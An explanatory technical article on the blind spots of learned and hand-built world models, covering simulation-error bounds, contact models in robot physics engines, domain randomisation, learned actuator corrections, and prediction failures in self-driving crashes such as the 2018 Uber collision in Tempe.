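# What learned and hand-built world models leave out

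## What is a world model, and what does it mean for one to miss something?

A world model takes the current state of some part of the world and an action, and predicts what happens next. Every flight simulator contains one, and so does the software a self-driving car uses to predict where a cyclist will be two seconds after the car brakes. Engineers can write the prediction rules by hand or train a neural network on recordings, in which case the rules are the network's weights. Either way, the model is far smaller than the world, so it leaves things out, which is usually harmless unless the missing thing determines the outcome. Engineers now train robots and vehicles inside such models, plan with them, and use them to judge whether a machine is ready for release.

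The term "world model" is used loosely. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay by World Labs, a company that builds generative 3D models, traces it to Kenneth Craik's 1943 proposal that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality. The essay points out that the term now covers both a video generator whose flames look beautiful but are physically impossible and a physics engine that simulates combustion accurately. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) reserves the term for learned models. Comparing learned and hand-written models requires the wider sense, which includes the physics engine.

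### A gripper and a peach

Suppose a robot arm has to lift a ripe peach out of a bowl. The *state* is the complete description of the scene at one moment: where the peach lies, how heavy and ripe it is, how slippery its skin is, how fast each finger is moving, how warm the motors are. No robot has access to all of that, only to *observations*, such as a camera image and its joint angles. The image shows the colour of the skin but not the bruise underneath. An *action* is one command to the motors, such as closing the fingers by two millimetres. The *policy* is the rule or network that chooses the actions. In Zhu's definition, it uses the whole history of observations and past actions, which makes sense here because a few moments of lifting can reveal the peach's weight when a single image cannot.

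The world moves from state $s_t$ to state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, where $a_t$ is the action. A world model approximates $p$. Its predictions are *action-conditioned*, meaning each one holds for a specified sequence of actions. The survey *World Models* (2026) treats this as one of the properties that separate a world model from an ordinary forecaster, since it makes it possible to predict what would happen if the robot did something else.

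A *rollout* chains such predictions. The model predicts the situation after the first action, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the second, and so on. Twenty steps of a tenth of a second give two seconds of predicted reaching. Errors carry over from one step to the next. If step three puts the peach five millimetres too far left, step four starts from the wrong place.

### Hand-built and learned models

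In a *hand-built model*, people chose the variables and wrote the rules. A physics engine for the peach stores a position, a mass and a friction coefficient, and applies Newton's laws and a contact model, the equations for the forces between touching bodies. Some of the numbers may come from data, through a process engineers call system identification. They record how the arm responds to commands and choose the parameters that best reproduce the recordings. The model is still hand-built, because a person decided which quantities to include and how they interact.

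In a *learned world model*, the rules are the weights of a network trained on recorded data. A *video world model* is a learned model that outputs future camera images. Other learned models predict a latent state, a compact list of numbers that the network computes from the images. Nobody writes down a friction coefficient in either case, and usually nobody can look one up afterwards. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, reviewed 163 papers that implement world models and found only 6 with an interface for querying an object's state or a physical parameter while the model runs.

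Learned and hand-built world models serve the same purposes. A policy can train in the model, where dropping a peach does no damage. A robot can plan with the model by simulating many action sequences, carrying out the first action of the best one, and then planning again. Engineers can also run a finished policy in the model to estimate how well it will do in reality, which is called *policy evaluation*.

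Most real systems combine hand-built and learned models. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes residual models, in which a network learns to correct the output of a hand-built simulator. One simulator for fast drones combines a standard model of propeller aerodynamics with a network that predicts the remaining forces and torques. According to the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026), a book-length overview, simulators for legged robots often contain a learned model of the motors, and some pipelines use a physics engine to move the objects and a generative network to generate the camera image. "Hand-built" and "learned" therefore often describe parts of a system, and an audit may have to treat each part differently.

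### Five ways to miss something

An *omission*, or blind spot, is something in the world that affects the outcome but that the model does not represent, or represents as if it never happened. Whether a gap counts as an omission depends on the question. *Physical AI* gives the example of a logo on a container, which is irrelevant to whether the contents will spill but essential for identifying a chemical. Similarly, a model that leaves out a sticker on a peach loses important information if it is used for sorting, but not if it is used for lifting.

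The simplest way for a world model to miss something is to have an **absent variable**, a quantity it doesn't represent. A model without a variable for ripeness can't distinguish a hard peach from a soft one. Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026) built simulated scenes around this problem in *Physically Viable World Models*. In one scene, a ball rolls down a ramp into a small tower of blocks. The tower's shape stays fixed while its material changes, for example from wood to steel, so collisions that start out looking the same end differently. More footage of towers standing still would not help, because the difference appears only when something hits them.

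A model has an **absent mechanism** when it includes the relevant quantities but lacks a rule that connects them. A simulator may store the force of the fingers and the softness of the peach but still treat the peach as perfectly rigid, so squeezing never bruises it. *Physical AI* describes a hypothetical case in which office robots at one site stall while pulling drawers open, although the simulated drawer opens easily. The real drawer has a soft-close damper and a catch that the simulated one lacks.

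A **wrong parameter** is a milder fault. The model has the variable and the rule, but the number is wrong, as when an engineer enters the friction of a dry peach and the real one is wet. Calibration can fix this, and it can also help show whether the parameter was the problem. If some value makes the model match measurements under new loads and speeds, the parameter was probably at fault. If no value does, the model is missing something. However, different combinations of motor strength, payload and controller settings can produce nearly identical motion, so a good fit can hide two errors that cancel out.

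A model can also miss a **situation absent from the data**. If skilled operators made the recordings, these may contain no dropped peaches. The network still outputs something when a peach begins to slip, but its training never corrected that output.

The last way a model can miss something is by dropping a **detail that the training objective did not reward**, even though the recordings contain it. A peach stem covers perhaps a hundred pixels of a million, so a network scored on average pixel error can blur the stem and barely raise its error, although the stem is what a finger catches on. Researchers call the wider problem objective mismatch. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) describes it as a gap between the score used in training, typically one-step likelihood or reconstruction error, and performance in control, which is what matters. One response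 is value equivalence, which means training the model to predict the consequences for reward correctly without requiring it to get anything else right.

In principle the two kinds of model are exposed to these faults as follows.

| Way to miss something | Hand-built model | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Absent variable | Yes, if nobody wrote it in | Yes, if the sensors did not record it and the history gives no clue to it |
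| Absent mechanism | Yes, if nobody wrote it in | Yes, though the cause usually lies in the data, the objective or the network's design |
| Wrong parameter | Yes | Hard to separate out, since no single weight stands for friction |
| Situation absent from the data | Only through fitted parameters and learned parts | Yes |
| Detail the objective did not reward | Rarely, though engineers drop details to save computing time | Yes |

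Each kind of model also has an advantage over the other. A network trained on recordings of a real robot can learn the effects of its friction, gear play and delays, along with effects that no engineer has named. A hand-built model can be right about events that nobody has recorded. For example, its equation for gravity applies to a peach falling from a height that is not in any recording. How much either advantage helps in practice is an empirical question.

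### From one-step error to the value of a policy

Reinforcement learning trains a policy using rewards, and its standard result on how much damage a small model error can do is the *simulation lemma*. The lemma concerns the *value* of a policy, which is the expected sum of its future rewards, each multiplied by a discount $\gamma$ for every step into the future. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of a reward now. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no value can exceed $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$.

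Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the lemma with its constants. For any policy and any starting state,

$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $V$ is the policy's value in reality and $\hat V$ is its value in the model. The largest error in the predicted reward at any state is $\varepsilon_R$. The largest error in the predicted next-state probabilities is $\varepsilon_T$, calculated by adding up the absolute differences over all possible next states. If the true chance that the peach slips is half a percent and the model's estimate is zero, the estimate is half a percentage point too low for slipping and half a point too high for holding, so $\varepsilon_T = 0.01$.

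The proof bounds the error from each step and adds these errors up. In one step, the model's reward can be off by $\varepsilon_R$. The model can also assign $\varepsilon_T/2$ of the probability to wrong states. A wrong state can differ in value by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so after one step of discounting this adds at most $\gamma\varepsilon_T/(2(1-\gamma))$. Each later step can add the same total error, discounted once more. Summing this series divides the one-step bound by $1-\gamma$, which gives the formula.

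At a discount of 0.99, the bound is $100\,\varepsilon_R + 4{,}950\,\varepsilon_T$, on a scale that ends at 100. An $\varepsilon_T$ of 0.01 allows an error of up to 49.5, about half the scale. When $\varepsilon_T$ is slightly above 0.02, the bound exceeds 100 and no longer excludes any possible error.

The lemma exaggerates, because its proof lets the model misplace fresh probability at every step, until the total exceeds all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr correct for this and obtain

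$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon_T/2)},$$

which for $\varepsilon_R = 0$ and $\varepsilon_T = 0.01$ comes to 33.1. No smaller bound is possible, and the worst case that proves it fits the peach well. Let the robot earn 1 for every step in which it holds the peach, and let the peach slip for good with probability 0.005 per step. The true value is 66.9. A model without slipping predicts 100. An omission worth half a percent per step has cost a third of the value.

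The transition term grows with longer horizons and larger rewards. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) stresses that it grows with the square of the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$. At a discount of 0.999, the multiplier on $\varepsilon_T$ is 499,500, about a hundred times larger than at 0.99, while the scale of returns is only ten times larger. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states the lemma for rewards up to any maximum, and the transition term grows in proportion to that maximum. A version in *On Training in Imagination* (2026) measures error as a distance between states, which suits robots better, but it holds only if small differences between states hardly grow from step to step (by about 1% at most, at a discount of 0.99). Physical contact tends to break that condition, since a millimetre can decide whether a finger catches the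 peach.

### Why average accuracy hides omissions

The $\varepsilon_T$ in the lemma is the largest error at any state. Developers normally measure the average error over recorded data, which can be very low even when the model leaves out the one event that matters.

Suppose a driving model predicts every outcome correctly except crashes, which it predicts as safe passes. If 1 manoeuvre in 10,000 ends in a crash, the model is 99.99% accurate. If each crash causes a loss of 1,000,000 units, the true expected loss per manoeuvre is 1,000,000 / 10,000 = 100 units, but the model predicts 0.

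A second model predicts every crash correctly, but in one safe pass in a hundred it predicts a jolt that doesn't happen, at a cost of 1 unit. It makes about a hundred times as many mistakes as the crash-blind model and is 99% accurate, but its predicted cost is 100.01. Anyone who chooses between the two by accuracy picks the wrong one. Testing on held-out recordings may not reveal the crash-blind model's flaw, because about nine in ten test sets of 1,000 manoeuvres contain no crash, and the model scores 100% on those.

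If crashes happen at random, $\varepsilon_T$ is 0.0002, and with 1,000,000 at stake the lemma bounds the error in the discounted total at 990,000. The actual error is about 10,000 if the car returns to the road after each crash. The bound shows that the fault could cause a large error, but it is a poor estimate of that error, and computing it requires already knowing how often crashes happen.

Average error is an even weaker guide when a model is used for planning, because a planner considers actions that the recordings may not contain. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a planner's loss is at most twice the largest gap between predicted and true cost among the plans it considers. It also proves that average error on the data puts no limit on that gap once plans lead outside the data, so a model can be perfect on every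 recorded state and wrong by any amount elsewhere. The dangerous error is underestimating a plan's cost, as when the model predicts a safe pass and the real outcome is a crash.

*One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (Cheung and He, 2026) provides some experimental support. Cheung and He continued training a latent world model for PushT, a simulated task of pushing a block to a target. The first pass through the data improved both prediction and planning. Over the next 15 saved versions, one-step error varied by a further 15% but had almost no correlation with planning success (−0.010). The evaluation could not detect differences smaller than roughly 4 to 7 percentage points, so it may have missed a small gain. Planning success differed much more between regions of the workspace. Before the extra training, the planner succeeded in 100% of trials that began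 where the recordings were dense and in 80% of those that began where they were sparse.

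## What do hand-built physics simulators leave out?

Robot simulators give very similar results when no objects are touching. They all compute nearly the same path for a peach in free fall, which follows Newton's laws. Their results start to differ when the peach lands, because the forces between touching bodies depend on tiny deformations that would take too much computation to simulate in full. Engineers approximate these forces instead, and their approximations matter a great deal because robots do most of their useful work through contact.

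### How a simulator computes a contact

A simulator advances in small time steps, often about a millisecond long. In each step it finds the pairs of bodies that touch or overlap, usually approximating their detailed surfaces with simple shapes such as boxes and spheres. For each pair it computes the gap or depth of overlap, and the direction in which they would separate. It then computes the contact forces, adds them to gravity and the motor torques, and updates every body's velocity and position.

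The engines differ mainly in how they compute the forces. For perfectly rigid bodies with a gap $\phi$ between them and a pushing force $f$, the textbook rule is

$$\phi \ge 0, \qquad f \ge 0, \qquad \phi f = 0.$$

Bodies cannot overlap, they can push but not pull, and they push only while they touch. Coulomb's law of friction limits the sideways force to at most $\mu$ times the pushing force, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. Finding forces that meet all these conditions exactly is slow when there are many contacts, since every force affects the others. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (Acosta, Yang and Posa, 2021) compared three popular engines that each avoid the full problem in a different way.

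**Drake** lets bodies overlap slightly and computes the force from the overlap:

$$f_n = k\,(1 + b\,\dot\delta)_+\,\delta_+.$$

Here $\delta$ is the depth of overlap, $\dot\delta$ is the speed at which it grows, $k$ is a stiffness and $b$ controls how much energy the impact loses. The plus signs replace negative values with zero, so a contact never pulls. Take $k = 10{,}800$ newtons per metre and $b = 0.4$ seconds per metre, which Acosta and colleagues fitted for a small acrylic cube. An overlap of one millimetre then gives 10.8 newtons at rest, 15.1 while the cube presses in at one metre per second and 6.5 while it leaves at that speed. Because the force is weaker as the cube leaves, the cube gets back less energy than it put in. The model uses the overlap in place of the real material's deformation, which it does not simulate. Drake also smooths Coulomb's law so that friction depends on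 sliding speed, so a block that should stay at rest on a slope creeps downhill very slowly.

**MuJoCo**, a favourite in reinforcement learning, sets a target for the acceleration at the contact:

$$a_n \approx (-k\delta - b\dot\delta)\,d(\delta) + (1 - d(\delta))\,a_0.$$

Here $a_0$ is the acceleration without contact, $d$ is close to 1, and acceleration is positive when it deepens the overlap. The rule therefore acts mostly like a damped spring that returns the overlap to zero. MuJoCo finds the forces by solving a convex optimisation problem, which computers can solve quickly and which here has exactly one solution. To allow this, it drops the strict rule that bodies push only when they touch, so simulated objects can glide at a small distance from each other. Heavy softening also makes sliding resemble motion through syrup. *Physical AI* notes that a softened contact can let a tightly fitting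 part slide into a hole where the real part would jam. For a rubber fingertip, however, a well-calibrated soft contact can be more accurate than a rigid one.

**Bullet**, which began as a computer graphics engine, keeps the rigid rule and Coulomb's law but may not solve them fully. It adjusts one contact at a time, holding the others fixed, and repeats the cycle until the forces settle or it reaches a maximum number of rounds. If it hits that limit first, it returns an unfinished answer and relies on a spring-and-damper term to push overlapping bodies apart. The stiffness and damping that a user enters are settings for this numerical correction, although they share their names with material properties.

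When a simulator calculates contact force from how far two objects overlap, a small error in position causes a large error in force. Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Contact-UAN*, using a MuJoCo model of a humanoid robot. Raising the standing robot by 2 millimetres roughly halved the force under its feet, and tilting it by 2 degrees changed the supporting torque by about 45%.

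### Tossed cubes and a jumping robot

Acosta and colleagues tested the three engines on 550 recorded tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table. They started each simulated toss from the recorded position and velocity, and searched for the friction, stiffness and damping that best matched the simulated paths to the recorded ones on average. They also measured the cube's friction directly by tilting the surface. The last column below follows from Coulomb's law, which says that an object starts to slide when the tangent of the slope angle exceeds the friction coefficient $\mu$.

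| | Mean position error (share of cube width) | Mean rotation error | Friction coefficient | Slope at which the cube slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5% | 16.5° | 0.10 (fitted) | 6° |
| MuJoCo | 25.1% | 21.7° | 0.22 (fitted) | 12° |
| Bullet | 14.9% | 16.5° | 0.36 (fitted) | 20° |
| Real cube | – | – | 0.18 (measured) | 10° |

Drake and Bullet misplaced the cube by about 1.5 centimetres on average, which is good for a tumbling object. The rotation errors varied more. Their standard deviation was about 20 degrees in every engine, at least as large as the mean, because a few tosses had very large errors.

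Part of the reason is that Drake and Bullet produced too little rebound. The real cube rebounded at about an eighth of its impact speed. The difference hardly mattered on most tosses, but occasionally the simulated cube slid where the real one bounced, and the two came to rest on different faces. MuJoCo's cube bounced more, but its impacts were too soft and lasted too long. Acosta and colleagues could tune away the excess bouncing for a single toss, but no setting improved MuJoCo's average over all tosses, which suggests that the contact law itself is at fault. All three engines did poorly on some of the same tosses. Many of these involved an edge or corner striking the table with friction, though Acosta and colleagues found no property that cleanly separated them from the rest.

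The other data set consisted of 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot. Acosta and colleagues fed the recorded motor torques into the simulators and compared the simulated motion with the recorded motion during the 50 milliseconds around landing. They left Bullet out because it has no built-in way to represent the inertia that Cassie's motors and gearboxes add to its joints. Drake and MuJoCo both closely reproduced the vertical speed of the pelvis, including its change during impact.

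The largest errors came from landings in which the rear of the feet touched down first. The real robot twisted a little around the points of contact, and the simulated robots twisted more, whatever the contact parameters. Acosta and colleagues suggest that the shape of the contact causes this difference. A real foot touches the ground over a small patch, which resists twisting. In both simulators, contact forces act at single points, and a force at a point cannot resist rotation about that point.

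Overall, they found that the engines capture most of the motion and that a wide range of contact parameters works. This result covers only 50 milliseconds, a window they chose so that errors elsewhere in the robot model, such as wrong spring constants or joint damping, would have little time to grow. The experiment therefore tests the contact laws well, but it is only a weak test of whether a simulator can predict a whole walk.

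### When a parameter absorbs missing physics

The best-fitting friction coefficient was 0.10 in Drake, 0.22 in MuJoCo and 0.36 in Bullet, even though the cube and table were the same. (The original journal version printed incorrect parameters for Bullet, which Acosta and colleagues later corrected.) The data constrained these values, since many tosses involved sliding and the error grew as friction moved away from the best value. Acosta and colleagues suggest that each engine may need a different value to make up for effects it does not model. If so, the coefficient partly describes friction and partly compensates for other errors.

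The compensation works for tosses but may fail for another task. Suppose a robot carries the cube on a tray and a planner has to decide how far the tray can tilt. With Bullet's fitted friction value, the planner would accept a tilt of 15 degrees, but the real cube slides off at about 10. With Drake's value, the planner would reject safe tilts. Both numbers are labelled "friction" in the file and look plausible, so only an independent measurement, such as the tilt test, would reveal the problem.

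Agreement between simulators can't replace that measurement. The friction fitted to Cassie's landings was 0.45 in Drake and 0.43 in MuJoCo, but Cassie's feet barely slid, so almost any sufficiently high value would have fitted about as well.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, report a more extreme case. They used MuJoCo as a stand-in for reality and recorded a two-legged robot walking on a slippery floor (friction coefficient 0.25). They then fitted the mass and friction in another simulator, NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, to the recordings. The fitted friction coefficient was 0.89, and a policy trained with that value failed every test on the slippery floor. The two engines compute contact differently, and only mass and friction could be adjusted, so the fitted friction may have compensated for other differences between the engines. With a 15 kg load on a normal floor,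 the same procedure produced a policy that succeeded 96% of the time.

### Motors, soft objects, air and sensors

Simulators have many gaps besides contact. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot data, separates errors in geometry from errors in dynamics. Engineers can often remove geometric errors, such as wrong joint limits or misaligned coordinate frames, by modelling the robot accurately. Errors in dynamics are harder to remove because current physics engines only partly capture delays, gear play, friction and deformation.

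Motors are a major source of error. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, most simulators assume that a motor delivers the requested torque instantly and in proportion to the command. Real motors lag behind and have dead zones. Their driver electronics add a delay of hundreds of microseconds and cap the current, and their firmware often filters commands in ways outside engineers cannot inspect. The battery's voltage also drops under load, so the robot loses torque during fast movements. Simulators rarely include this drop because it also depends on the battery's temperature and age. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of robot hands, also lists static friction in the gears, torque limits at high speed and an imprecise relation between current and torque. All of these can change as the machine wears or heats up.

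Most robot simulators also assume rigid bodies, so they can't model a peach bruising or a robot arm bending. Other engines can simulate soft objects, but they need measurements of the material, such as a particular sponge's stiffness and friction. *Physical AI* describes one method that guarantees, under its assumptions, that deformable bodies never pass through each other, but it doesn't supply those measurements. Turbulent air and water move chaotically, so even a perfect model would soon diverge from the real flow if its starting point were slightly off.

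Simulated sensors tend to be too clean. Many simulators add random noise of constant strength, but a real depth camera's noise varies with distance and surface, and whole patches of the image go missing at the edges of objects. Touch is even harder to simulate. *Beyond Binary* (2026) trained a robot hand in IsaacLab, a training framework from NVIDIA, and found the simulator's estimates of sideways forces at the fingertips unreliable. The researchers removed these forces from the policy's input, both in simulation and on the real hand. They gave up a signal that can warn that an object is about to slip in return for more reliable transfer to the real hand.

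### Why randomisation cannot add a mechanism

Engineers know about most of these gaps and have a standard way of living with them. In *domain randomisation*, they train a policy in thousands of variants of the simulator, each with different masses, friction coefficients, delays and so on. In symbols, training looks for the policy parameters $\theta$ that achieve

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\big[J(\pi_\theta; \xi)\big],$$

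where $\xi$ is the list of simulator parameters, $p$ is the distribution from which the engineers draw them and $J$ is the policy's expected return in the simulator with those parameters. A policy that succeeds across the whole range does not depend on any single value being right.

The method has a strong record. *Physical AI* reports that walking policies trained entirely in simulation, with randomised dynamics and learned motor models, now routinely work on real robots. It also describes how OpenAI used randomisation to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. The hand solved cubes that needed 15 face rotations in six of ten trials, and the hardest cubes, which needed 26, in two of ten.

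The limitation is that $\xi$ is a list people wrote, and every draw from $p$ gives the same equations with different numbers. In a hypothetical example from *Physical AI*, the simulation of an office drawer lacked the real drawer's damper and catch. Randomising the simulated drawer's mass and friction produces heavy, light, stiff and loose drawers, but none with a catch that holds until the pull is strong enough and then lets go. The engineers in the example first discover the damper and catch by pulling the real drawer with a force-sensing gripper. They can randomise the strength of each only after adding both to the model.

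Randomisation can still help with mechanisms nobody listed, if their effects resemble something that was randomised. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, expected errors of up to about 20% in their robot's modelled inertia because the design files left out cables and electronics, so they trained in 30 variants of the robot with shifted masses and joint positions. The policies kept working through more than three months of wear, even after engineers installed a drive with a spring three times stiffer than the original. Many teams also push the simulated robot at random moments, which prepares a policy for disturbances of any origin. But these pushes do not depend on what the robot does, as the response of a drawer's catch does, so practising with them does not teach a policy that pulling harder will free the drawer.

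Widening the ranges can also make a policy perform worse. Dai and colleagues put a 15 kg load on a simulated two-legged robot weighing about 19 kg. A policy trained with loads of up to 3 kg completed 3% of its test segments. Another, trained with loads of up to 20 kg, completed none. It had learned to walk on its knees, which kept it stable across the whole range but did not count as upright walking. A third policy, trained on the same wide range but able to infer the current conditions from the robot's recent motion, completed 70%. Much of the harm from a wide range therefore comes from requiring one cautious behaviour for every condition. *World Translation* (2026) describes a trade-off between the two common remedies, in which randomisation gives up the best possible policy and fitting parameters leaves out any phenomenon outside the structure that engineers chose in advance.

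### Learned corrections

Engineers can also keep the hand-written equations and train a network to supply what is missing. Hwangbo and colleagues did this for ANYmal, a four-legged robot whose motors drive the joints through springs. An earlier hand-written model of these actuators had nearly a hundred parameters. In Hwangbo's simulator, a small network replaced the actuator model. It predicts the torque at a joint from the joint's velocity and position error, both now and at two moments in the preceding 20 milliseconds. The rest of the simulator, including the contact solver, stayed hand-built.

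Less than four minutes of recording gave the team over a million training samples, since the robot has 12 identical actuators. On held-out samples the network's torque error was 0.740 newton-metres, against 3.55 for an ideal motor that delivers every command instantly. On data from the trained walking policies, the errors rose to 0.966 and 5.74. Policies trained with the ideal motor fell before completing a single step on the real robot, as did policies trained with a hand-written actuator model that the team had tuned for more than a week. With a policy trained using the network, the real ANYmal ran at 1.5 metres per second, 25% faster than its previous record. The approach is still in use. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) describes a similar network for the Unitree Go1, a smaller four-legged robot, and reports serious difficulties in moving policies to the real machine before its team added the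 network.

Some networks correct a simulator by adjusting its predicted state after each step, and others adjust the command before the simulator processes it. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) also considers a network that adds torque at every simulation step. These torque corrections can express more than corrections to the policy's commands, because a policy issues commands less often than the simulator takes steps. *Physical AI* cites tests on a humanoid robot in which corrected commands produced more accurate motion than fitted parameters, randomisation or a learned correction to the predicted state.

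Hwangbo's method needs torque measurements, which many humanoid robots cannot provide. Fey and colleagues avoided the need for them on the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. They recorded 6.5 minutes of walking, replayed the recorded commands in the simulator and trained a network to adjust the commands until the simulated joints moved like the real ones. The replay has to start with the right forces under the feet, which depend on a millimetre or two of overlap between the feet and the floor. If those forces are wrong, the network learns to compensate for them as if they were motor errors. Fey and colleagues therefore trained other networks to infer the overlap from the robot's joint and motion sensors. In a test between two simulators, the robot stayed up for 20 seconds in 96.7% of runs with this method, compared with 49.8% with a cruder estimate of the overlap.

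On the real robot, policies trained in the corrected simulator used 20% less torque than the comparison policies at about the same speed, and their error in applying a commanded force was 43% smaller. At a commanded three metres per second, the comparison policy overheated its motors and triggered a protective shutdown, while the policy from the corrected simulator kept running. Only the comparison policies had trained with randomised robot parameters, so the experiment is also evidence that a learned correction can work better than randomisation when the simulator's error is in how it models the motors.

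Dai and colleagues trained their policies in a fully learned model. They trained the model first on simulated data and then on about 30 minutes of recordings from the real robot, made with 20 different policies. The original policy failed all five trials with a heavy load and all five on an oiled floor. The adapted policy succeeded in four of the five trials with the heavy load and all five on the oiled floor.

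A correction can repair only the part of the model engineers attach it to. The network of Fey and colleagues changes joint commands, so it can reproduce effects that look like a change in the command, but it can't add a missing catch to a simulated drawer. Its input covers only 60 milliseconds of joint motion at a time, and Fey and colleagues acknowledge that it does not capture the effect of motor temperature, which changes slowly and is hard to identify from a short recording. *World Translation* points to the assumption behind this weakness, common to most learned dynamics models, that recent observations reveal whatever the sensors do not measure. Engineers usually leave temperature out of hand-written motor models, whereas the learned correction misses it because a few minutes of walking contain too little evidence of its effect.

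## What do hand-built driving models leave out?

The world model in a self-driving car mostly has to predict where other people will go. No equation like Newton's laws covers that, so engineers have traditionally written rules, such as that a car in a lane will probably follow the lane and a pedestrian at a crosswalk will probably cross. These rules leave out whatever the engineers did not foresee or decided to ignore. Investigators and regulators have documented several such gaps, usually after a collision.

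### Objects, goals and maps

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives an unusually detailed public description of a driving system's rules. The NTSB was investigating a crash involving the system, which was in a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group.

Uber's software detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It estimated each object's position, heading and speed, and classified it as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other" if it could not identify the object. The class and the location determined the object's *goal*. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would usually get the goal of continuing along that lane. An "other" object got no goal, and the software assumed that it would stay where it was.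 The software then generated several possible paths from the goal and the object's *tracking history*, the list of places where it had already detected the object. If one crossed the car's own path, the car slowed down or steered around the object.

The system also relied on a detailed map. Employees drove each route by hand to record its lane markings, kerbs, signals, signs, slopes and buildings, and the software could take control only on routes they had mapped.

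A map can supply what the sensors miss, but it can also have gaps. In May 2024 an empty robotaxi from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), a mandatory recall filing with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists several conditions that all had to hold for such a collision. These included a map with no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface, and perception software that gave the pole a low "damage score". A correct map or a higher score should therefore have prevented the crash. Waymo corrected both in all 672 affected vehicles.

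### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a point with no crosswalk. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, and the NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct what the software predicted in that time.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
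| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, fully in its way |

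She was walking across the road from left to right the whole time, and none of these predictions has her doing that.

One reason, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical paper from the same investigation, was that the software ignored an object's tracking history whenever it reclassified the object. Estimating speed takes at least two positions, and a newly classified object had only one, so the software usually predicted that the object would stand still. If the object kept its class long enough to build up a new history, the software predicted its movement from the goal assigned to that class, which for vehicles and bicycles was to follow their lane.

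The other reason was that no class had the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. The software could still predict such a crossing from a person's observed speed if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. In Tempe it never did, so a crossing goal for pedestrians would not have helped by itself. Keeping the object's past positions might have helped, because a few seconds of them are enough to detect movement across the road, whatever the object's class.

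The car could still have stopped if the software had predicted the crossing 2.5 seconds before impact. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly the braking could build up. Under those limits, a car travelling at 44.6 miles per hour needs about 42 metres to stop, and at that speed it covers 42 metres in a little over two seconds. The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, when stopping would have required harder braking than the design allowed.

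Decision rules, which are separate from the world model, determined what the car did next. To avoid braking for false alarms, the software suppressed braking for one second after it detected an emergency. It was also designed not to brake hard if doing so would make a crash less severe but not prevent it. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

The NTSB named the probable cause as the failure of the human operator, who was looking at her phone, to watch the road. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. The crash took several failures at once, including the one in the prediction rules. The NTSB does not report which parts of the system were learned. Classifiers of this kind usually are learned, so a learned part may well have produced the unstable classes. The NTSB describes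 the missing goal and the discarded history as part of the design.

People at Uber knew that pedestrians cross away from crosswalks. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians, and their training included motorised dummies that stepped into the road. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash. That record is weaker evidence about the prediction rules than it seems, because an operator who brakes for a pedestrian prevents a bad prediction from ending in a crash.

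After the crash, Uber changed its software to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere and to keep an object's history when its class changed. It also stopped suppressing braking and left Volvo's emergency braking on. When it resumed testing, it at first drove only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 miles per hour.

### A bus that bends and a pickup towed backwards

Five years later, a driverless car hit a bus because of a more detailed model. The software of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, represented an articulated bus as two connected sections. On March 23, 2023, one of these buses pulled out of a stop in San Francisco in front of a Cruise car. The car detected both sections at first, but could no longer detect the front one as the bus moved into the car's lane. The bus then slowed down, but according to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software inferred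 that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 miles per hour. Nobody was injured.

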